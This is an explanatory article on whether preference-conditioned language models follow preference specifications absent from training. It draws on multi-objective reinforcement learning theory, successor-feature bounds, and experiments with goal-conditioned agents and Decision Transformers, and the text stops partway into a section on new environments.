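# Do preference-conditioned language models generalize to preference specifications never seen in training?

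## What preference-conditioned models are, and what counts as an unseen preference

A preference-conditioned language model takes a request and a preference specification, which describes what the person wants from the answer. The specification can be numbers or ordinary text. Developers train the model to vary its answer with the specification, so that one model can suit people who want different things. Users can enter specifications that were not in the training data, so the model's value depends a good deal on how it responds to them.

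A preference-conditioned model can be written as a policy, π(y | x, p), which gives the probability of each response y for a request x and a preference specification p. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*. A model aligned to one fixed preference is written π(y | x), without p. Its developers choose a single trade-off for all users, often an average over many people's ratings. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment" only for this case and calls systematic variation with the user's preference "controllability".

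A developer could instead train a separate model for each preference, but the compute required grows quickly. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Training separate models for eleven trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness took about 102 GPU hours, compared with about 9 for one conditioned model. The conditioned model's answers changed with the weights, as intended. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, it listed deer, ducks and other game with all the weight on helpfulness. With equal weights it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws and licences, and with all the weight on harmlessness it refused to answer.

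### Goals and weights in reinforcement learning

The idea has two origins in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward.

One is the goal-conditioned agent, which receives its goal as an input. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to move a box to a target position. The policy received the target's position along with the state of the arm and the box. It earned a reward of 0 when the box was within a set distance of the target and −1 otherwise, so each goal had its own reward function. When the arm missed, the algorithm also stored the attempt as if the box's final position had been the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues pointed out that an agent can learn in this way to reach a goal that never came up in training.

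Preference-conditioned models also descend from multi-objective agents, which receive several rewards at once and a weight for how much each one matters. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of planning a journey, where speed, cost, comfort and reliability conflict and the right balance changes on the day of an important meeting. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) trained a single network that takes the weights as an input and adjusts its behaviour to them. One of their cases was a virtual assistant whose users want either short exchanges or informative ones.

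A preference vector is a list of such weights, none of them negative, that sum to 1. With two objectives the possible vectors form a line segment, and with three they form a triangle. Preference space is the broader term for all the specifications a model could receive, including written ones.

### Reward models, weighted sums and the Pareto front

For a language model, the rewards usually come from reward models, which are trained to score responses on one objective each. Developers collect pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, then train the reward model r to minimize −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), where x is the prompt and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

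Linear scalarization turns several scores into one by taking their weighted sum, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ for two objectives. Suppose a tenant wants an email telling the landlord that the boiler has broken, and two reward models score four drafts for brevity and politeness out of 10:

| Draft | Brief | Polite | Sum at 50/50 | Sum at 80% brief, 20% polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blunt sentences | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
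| Long and gracious | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Middling | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Rambling and rather curt | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The rambling draft is worse than the middling one on both objectives, so nobody who cares only about those two should choose it. The other three drafts form the Pareto front, where switching from any one draft to another improves one objective but worsens the other.

The middling draft is on the front, but no choice of weights makes it the winner, because one of the two extreme drafts always gets a weighted score of at least 5.5. Hayes and colleagues explain that linear weights can pick out only the solutions on the outer, convex edge of the front. Tossing a coin between the blunt draft and the gracious one would average 5.5 on both objectives and so beat the middling draft, but the landlord would still receive one extreme or the other. This matters if the user cares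 about each single outcome rather than the average over many. For example, Hayes and colleagues remark that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine.

"Half brief, half polite" can therefore be a request for the highest weighted sum, in which case a blunt email is a correct answer, or for an email that is equally brief and polite, in which case the blunt email is a failure. Lee, Cho and Park train for the weighted sum. He, Yang and colleagues add a penalty when the average scores are too far from the preference vector. In their demonstration, an agent could gather wood or catch fish, and with the weighted sum alone it tended to neglect one of them. Researchers testing an unseen preference have to choose one of these meanings before they can count errors.

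### Three ways to state a preference

A prompt can include preference weights directly. Lee, Cho and Park turn the vector (0.8, 0.2) into the words "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", place them before the request, and add a short description of each objective. He, Yang and colleagues insert the numbers themselves, each after a marker for its objective. Weights give the relative importance of the objectives but don't specify how harmless or helpful the answer will be.

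Target scores specify the result a user wants, as the target position did for the robot arm. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) scored existing responses with reward models, added each response's scores to its prompt, and trained a model to reproduce the response from that prompt. A user can then enter the scores they want. Since few people know what a harmlessness score of 1.3 means, they also devised rules for converting weights into scores. Under their rule for two objectives, any objective with at least half the weight gets the highest score in the training data. An objective with a weight of 20% gets a score 40% of the way from the lowest to the highest.

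This conversion keeps each number inside its trained range, but the pair of numbers may still be unusual. Equal weights, for example, are converted to the top score on both objectives. In the dialogue data that Yang, Pan and colleagues used, responses clustered around middling scores, with very few near the front. They generated extra responses near the front to fill this coverage gap, a region of preference space that training or testing has barely sampled.

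Free text is the most flexible way to specify a preference. It often appears in the system message, which comes before the user's request and sets the terms for answering it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, observed that open models, unlike proprietary ones, did not adapt to preferences stated there. They suspected the cause was training data that repeated generic lines such as "You are a helpful assistant", since training doesn't teach a model to use an input that never varies. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 197,000 varied system messages for 66,000 instructions and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the result. One of the messages asks for a Python mentor who offers several solutions to a person with basic knowledge.

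Text can express wishes for which nobody has built a reward model. It also lacks a natural scale, so there is no obvious way to measure how far apart two system messages are, or to determine which messages lie between them in the way that 75% lies between 70% and 80%.

### Six meanings of "unseen"

Papers that report generalization to unseen preferences have tested quite different things. He, Yang and colleagues trained on eleven weightings of two objectives, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and tested on weightings in between. *MetaAligner* (2024), which revises other models' answers, was tested on whole objectives it had not seen, such as "Readable" and "Fair". Lee, Park and colleagues tested on 921 newly written system messages. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) keeps the stated preference but changes the situation, so the model has to infer what the preference implies there.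 Models including the GPT-5 series did worse at this than at following the preference as originally stated.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers a way to classify tests of generalisation. For example, an agent might train with friction from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. Friction of 0.7 with gravity at 1 then requires interpolation, because the value lies within the trained range. Setting both to 0.5 requires recombination, because the agent has seen each value but not the pair. Friction of 0.2 requires extrapolation beyond the trained range. The survey ranks difficulty roughly in that order and puts new categories, which have no numerical order, last. According to the survey, there is no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to produce correct behaviour on entirely unseen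 values without some prior knowledge. A language model has prior knowledge, because it has seen words like "funny" many times before any preference training, so the ranking may not fully apply to it.

The scheme needs some additions for preferences, because the same preference can be worded differently and a written specification can contain contradictions. The landlord email can illustrate all the cases. Suppose a model was trained on English emails with weights for brevity and politeness in steps of ten percentage points, Spanish emails with the two weights always equal, and word limits from 50 to 300.

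"Be 75% brief, 25% polite" falls between trained weights. A model handles it sensibly if its emails are, on average, at least as brief as at 70% and no briefer than at 80%. Only this order matters. Brevity need not change smoothly, because the four drafts above show that the best email can jump abruptly from one style to another as the weights shift.

A Spanish email at 80% brief is a new combination of familiar elements. The email should be in Spanish and shorter than the balanced Spanish one. Combinations are also a natural place to look for side effects, meaning unrequested changes in other attributes. For instance, switching to Spanish might make the email stiffly formal, or shortening it might remove the tenant's address.

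A limit of 20 words lies outside the trained range. A sensible email would mention the boiler, ask for a repair, and leave out the rest to stay within 20 words. An email of 50 words would suggest that the model had fallen back on the nearest limit from its training. Weights have a fixed range, so once training includes both ends, as in the work of He, Yang and colleagues, every new weighting of the same objectives is interpolation. Target scores have no such limit. A user may enter a score higher than any response has earned, and can then reasonably expect only the best response available.

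The specification "40% brief, 40% polite, 20% legally precise" adds legal precision, an objective that was not part of training. The email should become more precise about the landlord's duty to repair and stay polite. It is impossible to say how much more precise it should become, because no training example links the figure of 20% to an amount of legal precision. The direction of the change is therefore far easier to test than its size.

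New wording seems to be the mildest kind of novelty. "Keep it short, but don't be rude" means roughly the same thing as a setting seen in training, so it should produce roughly the same email. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish rewording from a change of value in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. Rephrasing a request for at least 400 words doesn't change the requirement, but asking for "around 450 words" does. They counted a case as passed only if a model satisfied all ten versions of a request. GPT-5, the most reliable of 46 models, had a score on this measure that was 18.3% lower, in relative terms, than its 95.9% accuracy on the original requests. The versions also included changed values and extra requirements, so wording accounts for only part of the drop.

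A model that ignores the preference specification is perfectly consistent under rewording, so consistency alone doesn't show that a model follows the specification. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) raises this problem for robot controllers that act on camera images and a written instruction. It also tests them with a wrong instruction and uses the success rates to compute (correct − wrong) / correct, the share of successes that depends on the instruction. For one controller, OpenVLA, the share was 97–100% in every group of tasks. An improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, relied on the instruction only where the tasks could not be done without it. A preference test should likewise include a specification with a different meaning, which should change the email.

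In the last case, the specification contradicts itself, as in "Write exactly five sentences, and at least ten." *SEIF* (2026) counts requirements as conflicting only if no possible output satisfies all of them, so a tight word limit is difficult but not contradictory. Competing weights are not contradictions in this sense, because a trade-off between brevity and politeness always has some solution. The opposed preferences that Wang and colleagues study, such as taking risks and avoiding them, are not contradictions either when the model receives one at a time. A model given a real contradiction behaves sensibly if it points out the problem and asks for clarification, or if it picks one requirement and tells the user which.

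### Visible and silent failures

Any of these cases can go wrong in ways the user notices at once. The email might be garbled, or in English when the user asked for Spanish, or the model might refuse to write it. The user can then rephrase the request or complain.

A silent failure is a fluent, plausible output that does not follow the specification and gives no sign of it. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observed in *Failing Loudly* that well-designed software should issue a warning when it meets unexpected inputs, whereas machine learning systems tend to "fail silently". *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of faults in the infrastructure that runs language models, explains why silent failures last longer than crashes. Engineers repair a crash because it triggers an alarm, but a faulty answer returned with a normal status code triggers none, so the fault stays in the system.

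In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked for an email that had to contain exactly five sentences but also at least ten sentences, and that had to open with a set greeting but also with an apology. GPT-4o returned a polished email without mentioning the contradictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed them and asked which version the user wanted. Across requests with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning any conflict 97.5% of the time, and even the best model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, alerted the user in only 45% of cases.

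A reader can find a contradiction in a request by rereading it. It is harder to check whether a model followed a weight, because no single email looks 75% brief. If a model treats a 75% weight on brevity exactly like a 50% weight, the tenant still receives a good email about a boiler. The error appears only when someone generates many emails at several settings and compares their average scores.

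## What theory guarantees for preferences outside the training set

The mathematical guarantees for unseen preferences come mostly from reinforcement learning and apply to preferences stated as numerical weights. Weights make it possible to calculate how much an agent can lose on a weighting it never trained on, provided it does well on a nearby one.

### One value function for many goals

A value function, V(s), estimates the total reward an agent will collect from a situation, or state, s onwards, normally for a single goal. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) made the goal g a second input and trained one neural network, V(s, g; θ) with parameters θ, to estimate the value of every pair of state and goal. The goal has the same role as the preference specification in a preference-conditioned language model.

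Their main design converts the state into one list of numbers and the goal into another, then combines the two lists into a value. Goals with similar descriptions tend to get similar lists, so what the network learns about one goal carries over to similar goals. In a small grid world, they trained the network on a random half of the possible goals, which covered every part of the grid, and its estimates were useful for the other half. In a maze of four rooms, they withheld all the goals in one room. Policy quality there was only 24%, on a scale from 0% for random behaviour to 100% for optimal behaviour.

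This kind of generalization is not guaranteed. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Successor Features Approximators* that using a neural network in this way means assuming that the correct values change smoothly with the task. Where they don't, good performance on one goal is little evidence of good performance on another.

### Reusing old policies under new weights

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a guarantee by assuming instead that the reward at each step is φ·w, a weighted sum of features. The vector φ records what happened, and w gives the importance of each feature. In one of their examples, an agent produces several goods whose prices vary. The production line stays the same, so φ keeps its meaning, and a new price list is a new w.

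For each policy π, the agent learns the successor features ψ(s, a), which are the expected totals of each feature after it takes action a in state s and then follows π. Later steps count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. The value of the policy under any weights is then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w.

When prices change, the agent can therefore re-evaluate all its old policies by multiplication, without further training.

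The agent then combines its stored policies by generalized policy improvement. In each state, it computes the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. It may follow one policy for a few steps and then switch to another. Barreto and colleagues proved that the combined policy is at least as good as the best stored policy under the new weights, if the value estimates are exact. If the estimates are wrong by up to ε, the combined policy can fall short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

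A second theorem compares the result with the best possible policy for the new weights:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance from w to the nearest trained weights + ε),

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. An agent that has solved a similar task can thus lose only a little. Barreto and colleagues suggest spreading trained weights across the space so that every new weighting lies close to one of them. In a follow-up, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, measure how far apart two tasks are by the largest difference between their rewards, rather than by the distance between weights.

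### A simpler bound and a three-policy example

Language models usually receive their scores once, for the complete response, so a simpler version without discounting is enough. Let J be the vector of a policy's average scores, or returns, so that the policy's value at weights w is w·J. Suppose policy j is optimal for the trained weights w_j, and let J* be the return vector of the best policy at the new weights w. The loss from using policy j at w is

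w·J* − w·J_j = (w − w_j)·(J* − J_j) + w_j·(J* − J_j).

The last term cannot be positive, because no policy beats policy j at w_j. Dropping it gives

loss ≤ (w − w_j)·(J* − J_j).

The loss from reusing policy j at a new weighting w is small if w is close to j's own weighting, or if the best policy at w has nearly the same scores as j. With two objectives scored from 0 to 1, if a share δ of the weight moves from one objective to the other, the loss is at most 2δ. He, Yang and colleagues trained at steps of 0.1, so every new weighting is within 0.05 of a trained one. If their model were optimal at all eleven trained settings, reusing the nearest setting would lose at most 0.1. The same spacing requires 66 settings for three objectives and 1,001 for five, so covering preference space this way soon takes a lot of training.

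Suppose a model could write the email about the broken boiler in three styles, with average scores for brevity and politeness of (1, 0) for a blunt style, (0.7, 0.7) for a tactful one and (0, 1) for a gracious one. The weighted scores are:

| Weight on brevity | Blunt | Tactful | Gracious | Loss without the tactful style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
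| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

Training only at the two extremes produces the blunt and gracious styles. At equal weights, each scores 0.5, which is a loss of 0.2 from the best possible score of 0.7. The bound on this loss for the blunt style is (−0.5, 0.5)·(−0.3, 0.7) = 0.5. It exceeds the actual loss by 0.3 because the dropped term is the blunt style's 0.3 advantage over the tactful style at the weights the blunt style was trained on. Adding the tactful style removes the loss at every weighting, including those not used in training.

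Generalized policy improvement would not have produced the tactful style here, because each email is a single choice among existing styles. Borsa and colleagues show that it can also fail over several steps. In their example, a traveller in a new city wants some mixture of good coffee and good food. One known place has the best coffee and another has the best food, but finding places that offer both takes a little research. A policy trained only for coffee or only for food goes straight to the best-known place without doing any research. Combining the two policies therefore doesn't lead to research either, and the result is suboptimal for most mixed preferences.

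A better choice of training weights solves this problem. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) prove that generalized policy improvement is optimal at every weighting if it is applied to a convex coverage set, which is a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every possible weighting. Their algorithm builds this set by training first at the extreme weights and then at "corner weights", where the best policy found so far changes. A 1988 theorem of Cheng implies that the largest remaining loss is always at a corner.

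With the three email styles, the algorithm would start with the blunt and gracious ones. Their scores cross at equal weights, so it would train there and find the tactful style. The new corners would be at 0.3 and 0.7, and training there would yield no improvement. Five training runs are therefore enough to prove that no weighting needs a fourth style. The proof requires each run to find the true optimum for its weights. If each run only comes within ε of that optimum, the final set is within ε of optimal at every weighting.

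### Smooth values and abrupt changes of policy

The value of a fixed policy is a straight line when plotted against the weight on brevity. The best achievable value at each weight is the highest of these lines, so it forms a convex curve. For the three styles, this curve falls from 1 to 0.7, stays flat between weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and then rises back to 1.

The best policy, however, can change abruptly when the weights change slightly. At a weight of 0.69 on brevity the tactful style is best, and at 0.71 the blunt style is. Switching between them drops politeness from 0.7 to 0, while the best achievable value rises only from 0.70 to 0.71. A sudden change in a model's answers is therefore an error only if it happens at the wrong weight. For example, if the model switched to the blunt style at 0.6, its weighted score would drop from 0.7 to 0.6.

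Optimal policies do have to change in a consistent direction. Let J₁ be optimal at w₁ and J₂ at w₂. Each is at least as good as the other at its own weights, and adding those two inequalities gives

(w₁ − w₂)·(J₁ − J₂) ≥ 0.

With two objectives, raising the weight on brevity never makes the best email less brief, as long as both weights are positive. Emails written at a brevity weight of 75% should therefore be at least as brief as those at 70%.

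Convexity also bounds the best value achievable at an unseen weighting. It is at most the straight-line average of the best values on either side, and at least the highest score that any policy already found would get there. One could tell from the two extreme styles alone that the best score at equal weights is between 0.5 and 1. A conditioned model that scored 0.4 there would certainly be failing, and one could tell this without knowing that the optimum was 0.7.

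### What weighted sums leave out

All these results use linear scalarization, so they cover only policies that are best under some weighting. They exclude the middling draft from the earlier table, which scores (5, 5). Such a policy lies below the straight line between two others, and some point on that line beats it on both objectives. Under any weighting, that point's score is an average of the scores at the line's two ends, so at least one end also scores higher than the policy.

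*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has an example with three actions whose rewards on two objectives are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the discount factor γ is above 0.5, an agent that alternates between the first two actions does better on both objectives than one that always chooses the third.

A guarantee about weighted sums therefore doesn't cover what users want when they want balance within each response. In *gTLO*, Dornheim (2022) instead trained a network that takes a minimum threshold for every objective except one and maximizes the remaining objective. If politeness must be at least 5, the briefest acceptable draft of the four earlier emails is the middling one. The distance bounds above do not apply to thresholds, because raising a minimum slightly can rule out the best draft.

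### Average and worst-case training

A conditioned model has to learn all its behaviours in one network. Developers usually draw preference vectors from a fixed distribution p and maximize the weighted score averaged over them. Lee, Cho and Park show in the appendix to their October 2026 paper how maximizing this average can sacrifice performance on rare preferences.

Training on the average score can favor a model that does worse on rare, hard preferences. Suppose 90% of training preferences are easy to serve and 10% are hard. One model scores 0.8 on the easy ones and 0.6 on the hard ones, for an average of 0.78. Another scores 0.9 and 0.5, for an average of 0.86. In general, if hard preferences have probability ε, and a model gains Δ on the easy ones while losing Δ on the hard ones, its average changes by (1 − 2ε)Δ, which is an increase whenever hard preferences make up less than half of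 the distribution. This tradeoff arises only if the network lacks the capacity or training to serve both groups well at once. A network that was optimal for every preference would also maximize the average under any distribution.

The worst-case alternative is to choose the network parameters θ that maximize the lowest expected score over a set 𝒫 of preference distributions:

max over θ of the minimum over p in 𝒫 of E[w·J].

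An adversary picks the distribution in 𝒫 on which the current model scores worst, and the model trains on that distribution. If 𝒫 contains every distribution over preferences, the adversary can put all the probability on the single worst preference, so poor performance in a small region is no longer averaged out.

The main guarantee of Lee, Cho and Park assumes that some setting of the network comes within ε of the best achievable score at every preference vector. That setting is then also within ε of the best worst-case score and of the highest weighted score at each preference. The assumption already contains most of what one would like to prove, that a single network can serve every preference well. Lee, Cho and Park measure the shortfall by comparing the conditioned model with separately trained models at a grid of weightings. As they state, the largest gap on the grid is only a lower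 bound on ε, since the gap may be larger at preferences between the grid points.

They also state that the converse fails, so a model with the best worst-case score may still serve some preferences badly. In an extreme case using the three email styles, a model that always wrote the tactful email would score 0.7 at every weighting. A model that switched perfectly between the styles would score higher near the extremes, but its lowest score would also be 0.7. The two are equal under the worst-case objective, although the first ignores the preference entirely. Averaged over evenly spread weightings, the first would score 0.70 and the second 0.79.

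A low score can mean either that the model serves a preference badly or that no high score is possible for that preference. Alegre and colleagues found this problem in an earlier method that always trains next on the weighting with the lowest value. In a simulated treasure hunt, the method learned no new policies after it found the best policy for the weighting with the lowest achievable value, and its results on other weightings remained suboptimal. Minimax regret, which researchers have tried with reinforcement learning agents, instead uses the shortfall from the best achievable score. The model that always writes tactful emails has a shortfall of 0.3 at the extremes, and the perfect model has none.

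Lee, Cho and Park restrict their adversary to Dirichlet distributions, whose parameters determine where the sampled preference vectors cluster. They limit these parameters so that the adversary can't concentrate on a single point and the model always trains on a range of preferences. The adversary can therefore miss the true worst case, but with two objectives and these limits, its lowest average score is at most about 0.14L above the true minimum, where L is the fastest rate at which the model's weighted score changes with the weights. If the score jumps at some weighting, no finite L exists and the bound fails.

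These guarantees apply to the objective, which the training algorithm only approximates. The adversary's update uses each response's rank within its batch rather than its actual score, and the paper calls this update a heuristic. A further penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point adds to ε. Evidence that the method works in practice therefore has to come from its experiments.

### From known weights to an unfamiliar specification

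The theorems on successor features assume that the agent has the new weights and can evaluate its stored policies under them. A preference-conditioned language model does not explicitly meet either assumption.

Borsa and colleagues divide the possible loss into two parts: the distance between the new weights and those for which the agent has a policy, and the error in the network's estimate of that policy's successor features. If the agent uses the network's policy for the new weights themselves, the distance is zero, but the error there may be large, and the theorem doesn't limit it. In their experiments in a three-dimensional room, adding the policy for the new weights to the trained policies sometimes made performance worse, especially on tasks with negative weights. They think errors in the network's estimates very likely explain this.

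A language model trained at 50% brevity could write tactful emails at that setting and blunt ones at 45%. Its trained behaviour would be good enough for both settings, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the network will reuse it at 45%. The distance bound applies to the numbers 0.50 and 0.45, while the model receives them as text. A developer could recover a guarantee by rounding each request to the nearest trained weights. This would ignore finer distinctions between requests, and the model would still have to be close to optimal at the trained weights.

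A free-text preference such as "Keep it short, but don't be rude" does not contain the weights that such a calculation needs, so someone or something has to infer them. Barreto and colleagues' agent can estimate unknown weights from rewards it observes in the new task, but a user who types one sentence supplies no rewards. Also, if the features cover only brevity and politeness, the stored successor features have no entry for legal precision, so no choice of weights can express a request for it.

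## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents given new goals or weights

Simulated agents allow cleaner tests of generalization than language models do, because the experimenter knows every goal and weight used in training and the simulator records whether the agent succeeded. The experiments below date from 2018 to 2025 and mostly use small networks trained from scratch.

### Robot arms and unseen target positions

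Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported the most direct test of unseen goals in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* They trained agents offline, from recorded attempts alone. In the first, simple problem, a point had to move across a plane to a target. The targets in the recordings lay mainly on the upper half of a circle, and the test targets lay on the whole circle and on another twice as wide. The same rule, to keep moving towards the target, works in every case.

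Plain imitation of the recorded actions learned this rule from clean expert recordings, but it also learned the mistakes in noisy ones. A pessimistic method, which assigns low values to actions missing from the data, stayed in the upper half even with expert recordings and generalized fairly well only when the data were plentiful and varied. Weighted imitation, which copies an action more strongly if it turned out better than expected, was the most reliable method.

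The researchers then built 26 tasks for a simulated robot arm or hand, including 17 that differed from the training data. In one group, every push in the training data started and ended on the right side of a table, and the tests moved the start, the target or both to the left. Each task had 200 random test goals, and the success rates below are averages over five training runs. WGCSL is an earlier weighted imitation method, and GOAT is the researchers' own.

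| Method | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 59.5% | 21.7% |
| Pessimistic value learning | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| Weighted imitation (WGCSL) | 88.1% | 62.1% |
| Weighted imitation (GOAT) | 91.2% | 70.9% |

Four of the 17 unfamiliar tasks change only the starting position and keep the target on the trained side. Without them, GOAT averages 68.1% and plain imitation averages 16.6%. Results also differ widely between tasks. GOAT moved the arm to targets on the untrained side 99.9% of the time. When it had to slide an object to targets farther away than those in training, it succeeded 25.1% of the time, compared with 77.4% for near targets.

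To find out which parts of GOAT mattered, Yang, Lin and colleagues added them one at a time to plain imitation, which had a 21.7% success rate on the unfamiliar tasks. Relabelling each attempt with a position it actually reached, as in hindsight experience replay, raised the rate to 28.8%. Giving more weight to better actions brought the largest gain, to 53.1%. Discarding the weaker actions and averaging several value networks raised it to 63.4%. Giving extra weight to situations where those networks' estimates differed, which tend to have little data, raised it to 67.9%. A change to how the networks learn values accounted for the rest of the improvement.

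The disagreement weighting compensates for coverage gaps. It follows from the same paper's proof that evenly spread training data minimize the worst possible mismatch between training and test when nothing is known about the test goals. In these experiments, though, the quality of the copied actions mattered much more than the evenness of the coverage.

### New weights within the trained range

For agents that receive weights, the envelope Q-learning of Yang, Sun and Narasimhan spreads training over preferences in two ways. It draws new random weights for each episode, and it later reuses the recorded steps with other random weights. The network estimates Q(s, a, w), a vector with the expected total of each objective after action a in state s under weights w. If a step earned rewards r and led to state s′, the training target for that step is

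r + γQ(s′, a′, w′),

where the algorithm picks the action a′ and the weights w′ that maximize w·Q(s′, a′, w′). An older method searches only over actions and keeps w fixed. Searching over w′ as well lets the agent use good behaviour that it found under different weights. This resembles generalized policy improvement, except that it happens during training and a single network learns the result.

In one test, the agent turned left or right at each fork of a tree to reach one of 64 fruits. Each fruit was the best choice for some weighting of six nutrients. On average, the agent's weighted score fell 0.6% short of the best possible, compared with 1.6% for the older method. Both methods came close to the optimum with 32 fruits and did worse with 128. In a restaurant-booking dialogue system, the agent completed more bookings as the weight on success rose relative to the weight on brevity. The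 training and test weights both came from the whole preference space, so these experiments tested interpolation.

Yang, Sun and Narasimhan also had agents infer hidden weights from rewards alone. They tested five versions of Super Mario, each rewarding a single objective, and the correct objective received the largest inferred weight in three. In the version that rewarded only defeating enemies, the inferred weights were 0.39 for coins and 0.23 for enemies.

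Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras (*PD-MORL*, 2022) point out that even random weights can produce uneven data. A robot that saves energy moves slowly and seldom falls, so its episodes last longer and supply more training steps than a fast robot's. Their algorithm has parallel workers collect data for different parts of preference space and also relabels steps with other weights.

PD-MORL also changes the training objective, because a weighted sum depends on the scale of each score. Suppose efficiency runs from 0 to 1, speed runs from 1 to 10, and efficiency has 90% of the weight. An option that scores 0.1 on efficiency and 10 on speed gets a weighted sum of 1.09 and beats one that scores 0.9 and 1, which gets 0.91. PD-MORL therefore multiplies the sum by a measure of how well the direction of the scores matches the direction of the weights, which ranks the second option higher. To correct for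 trade-offs that don't line up with the weights, it first trains separate agents at a few key weightings and interpolates between their results.

Basaklar and colleagues report hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area containing every pair of scores that at least one of the agent's solutions matches or beats. With 128 fruits, PD-MORL's hypervolume was 78% larger than that of envelope Q-learning. For a walking robot, it was 12% larger than that of a rival method that needed 263 separate policies and about eight times as many parameters. For a hopping robot, it was 7% smaller. The hopping robot's key agent with equal weights had scored 1,227 and 1,310, worse on both objectives than either agent trained at the extremes, so the interpolation started from poor scores.

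Hypervolume is a seriously limited measure of preference-following because it ignores which weights produced which solution. A model that wrote its blunt emails when asked for politeness and its gracious ones when asked for brevity would have the same hypervolume as a model that did the reverse. The 0.6% shortfall in the fruit tree task is better evidence of preference-following because it is the gap between the agent's score and the optimum at each weighting.

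Agents can also fail at the edges of the weight range. Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to move a particle to a goal while balancing time against fuel. The agent was close to optimal at most weightings. With all the weight on fuel, the best strategy is to stay still, but the agent kept accelerating slightly, using fuel without ever reaching the goal. This may be because they drew training weights uniformly, which almost never yields a weight of exactly zero.

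Offline training can leave much larger gaps. *MODULI* (2024) reports that real datasets often cover only a narrow range of preferences, and that existing offline methods follow preferences outside that range poorly. It proposes adding a component that learns how behaviour changes as the preference shifts and extrapolates that change beyond the data.

### Target returns above any in the data

*Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced an agent that receives a target return, or total reward, instead of weights. The agent is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, trained on recorded attempts at a task. It learns to predict the next recorded action from recent states and actions and the return still to come. At test time, a user enters a target return, and the program subtracts each reward from that target as the agent earns it.

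Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task across a wide range of targets. On some Atari games, such as Seaquest, the model could also extrapolate to targets above the best episode return in its data. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, found that the target hardly influences the model's actions, because the network attends little to that part of its input. Their version, which has a separate mechanism for attending to the target, came much closer to the requested returns. The two findings are compatible, since returns can rise with the target and still miss it by a wide margin.

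Despite the success in Seaquest, such models may fail to exceed the best return in their data. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives a two-step example. At each step, action 1 gives a reward of 0 and action 2 gives a reward of 1. The data contain one attempt that took action 1 and then action 2, and another that took them in the opposite order, so both attempts returned 1. The best possible return is 2, from taking action 2 twice. If a model treats a request for 2, which never appeared in training, like a request for 1, it picks its first action at random, because each action came first in one of the two attempts. Half the time it picks action 1 and can no longer reach 2, even though the data show that action 2 gives a reward of 1 at both steps. The proof assumes that the model handles unseen targets this way, and a real network might respond differently.

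*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the training objective does not constrain what the model does when the target return is far above the returns in the training data. It also describes a problem with luck. Suppose a safe action always pays 5, and a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every recorded attempt that earned 10 took the gamble, so a model asked for 10 will also gamble and earn 1 on average.

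*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) applies the same idea to a language model. Its method sorts the scores of recorded responses into bins, gives each bin its own token, and requests the top bin at test time. The requested scores are therefore always within the range seen in training, but the training data must already contain high-scoring responses.

### New environments as well as new weights

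A user may combine a new preference with a new situation. *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) tested eight algorithms in six simulated domains. The environment changed after every training episode, for example in its gravity or friction. The test environments mostly used the extreme values of these settings, and the algorithms that take weights as input received random weights.

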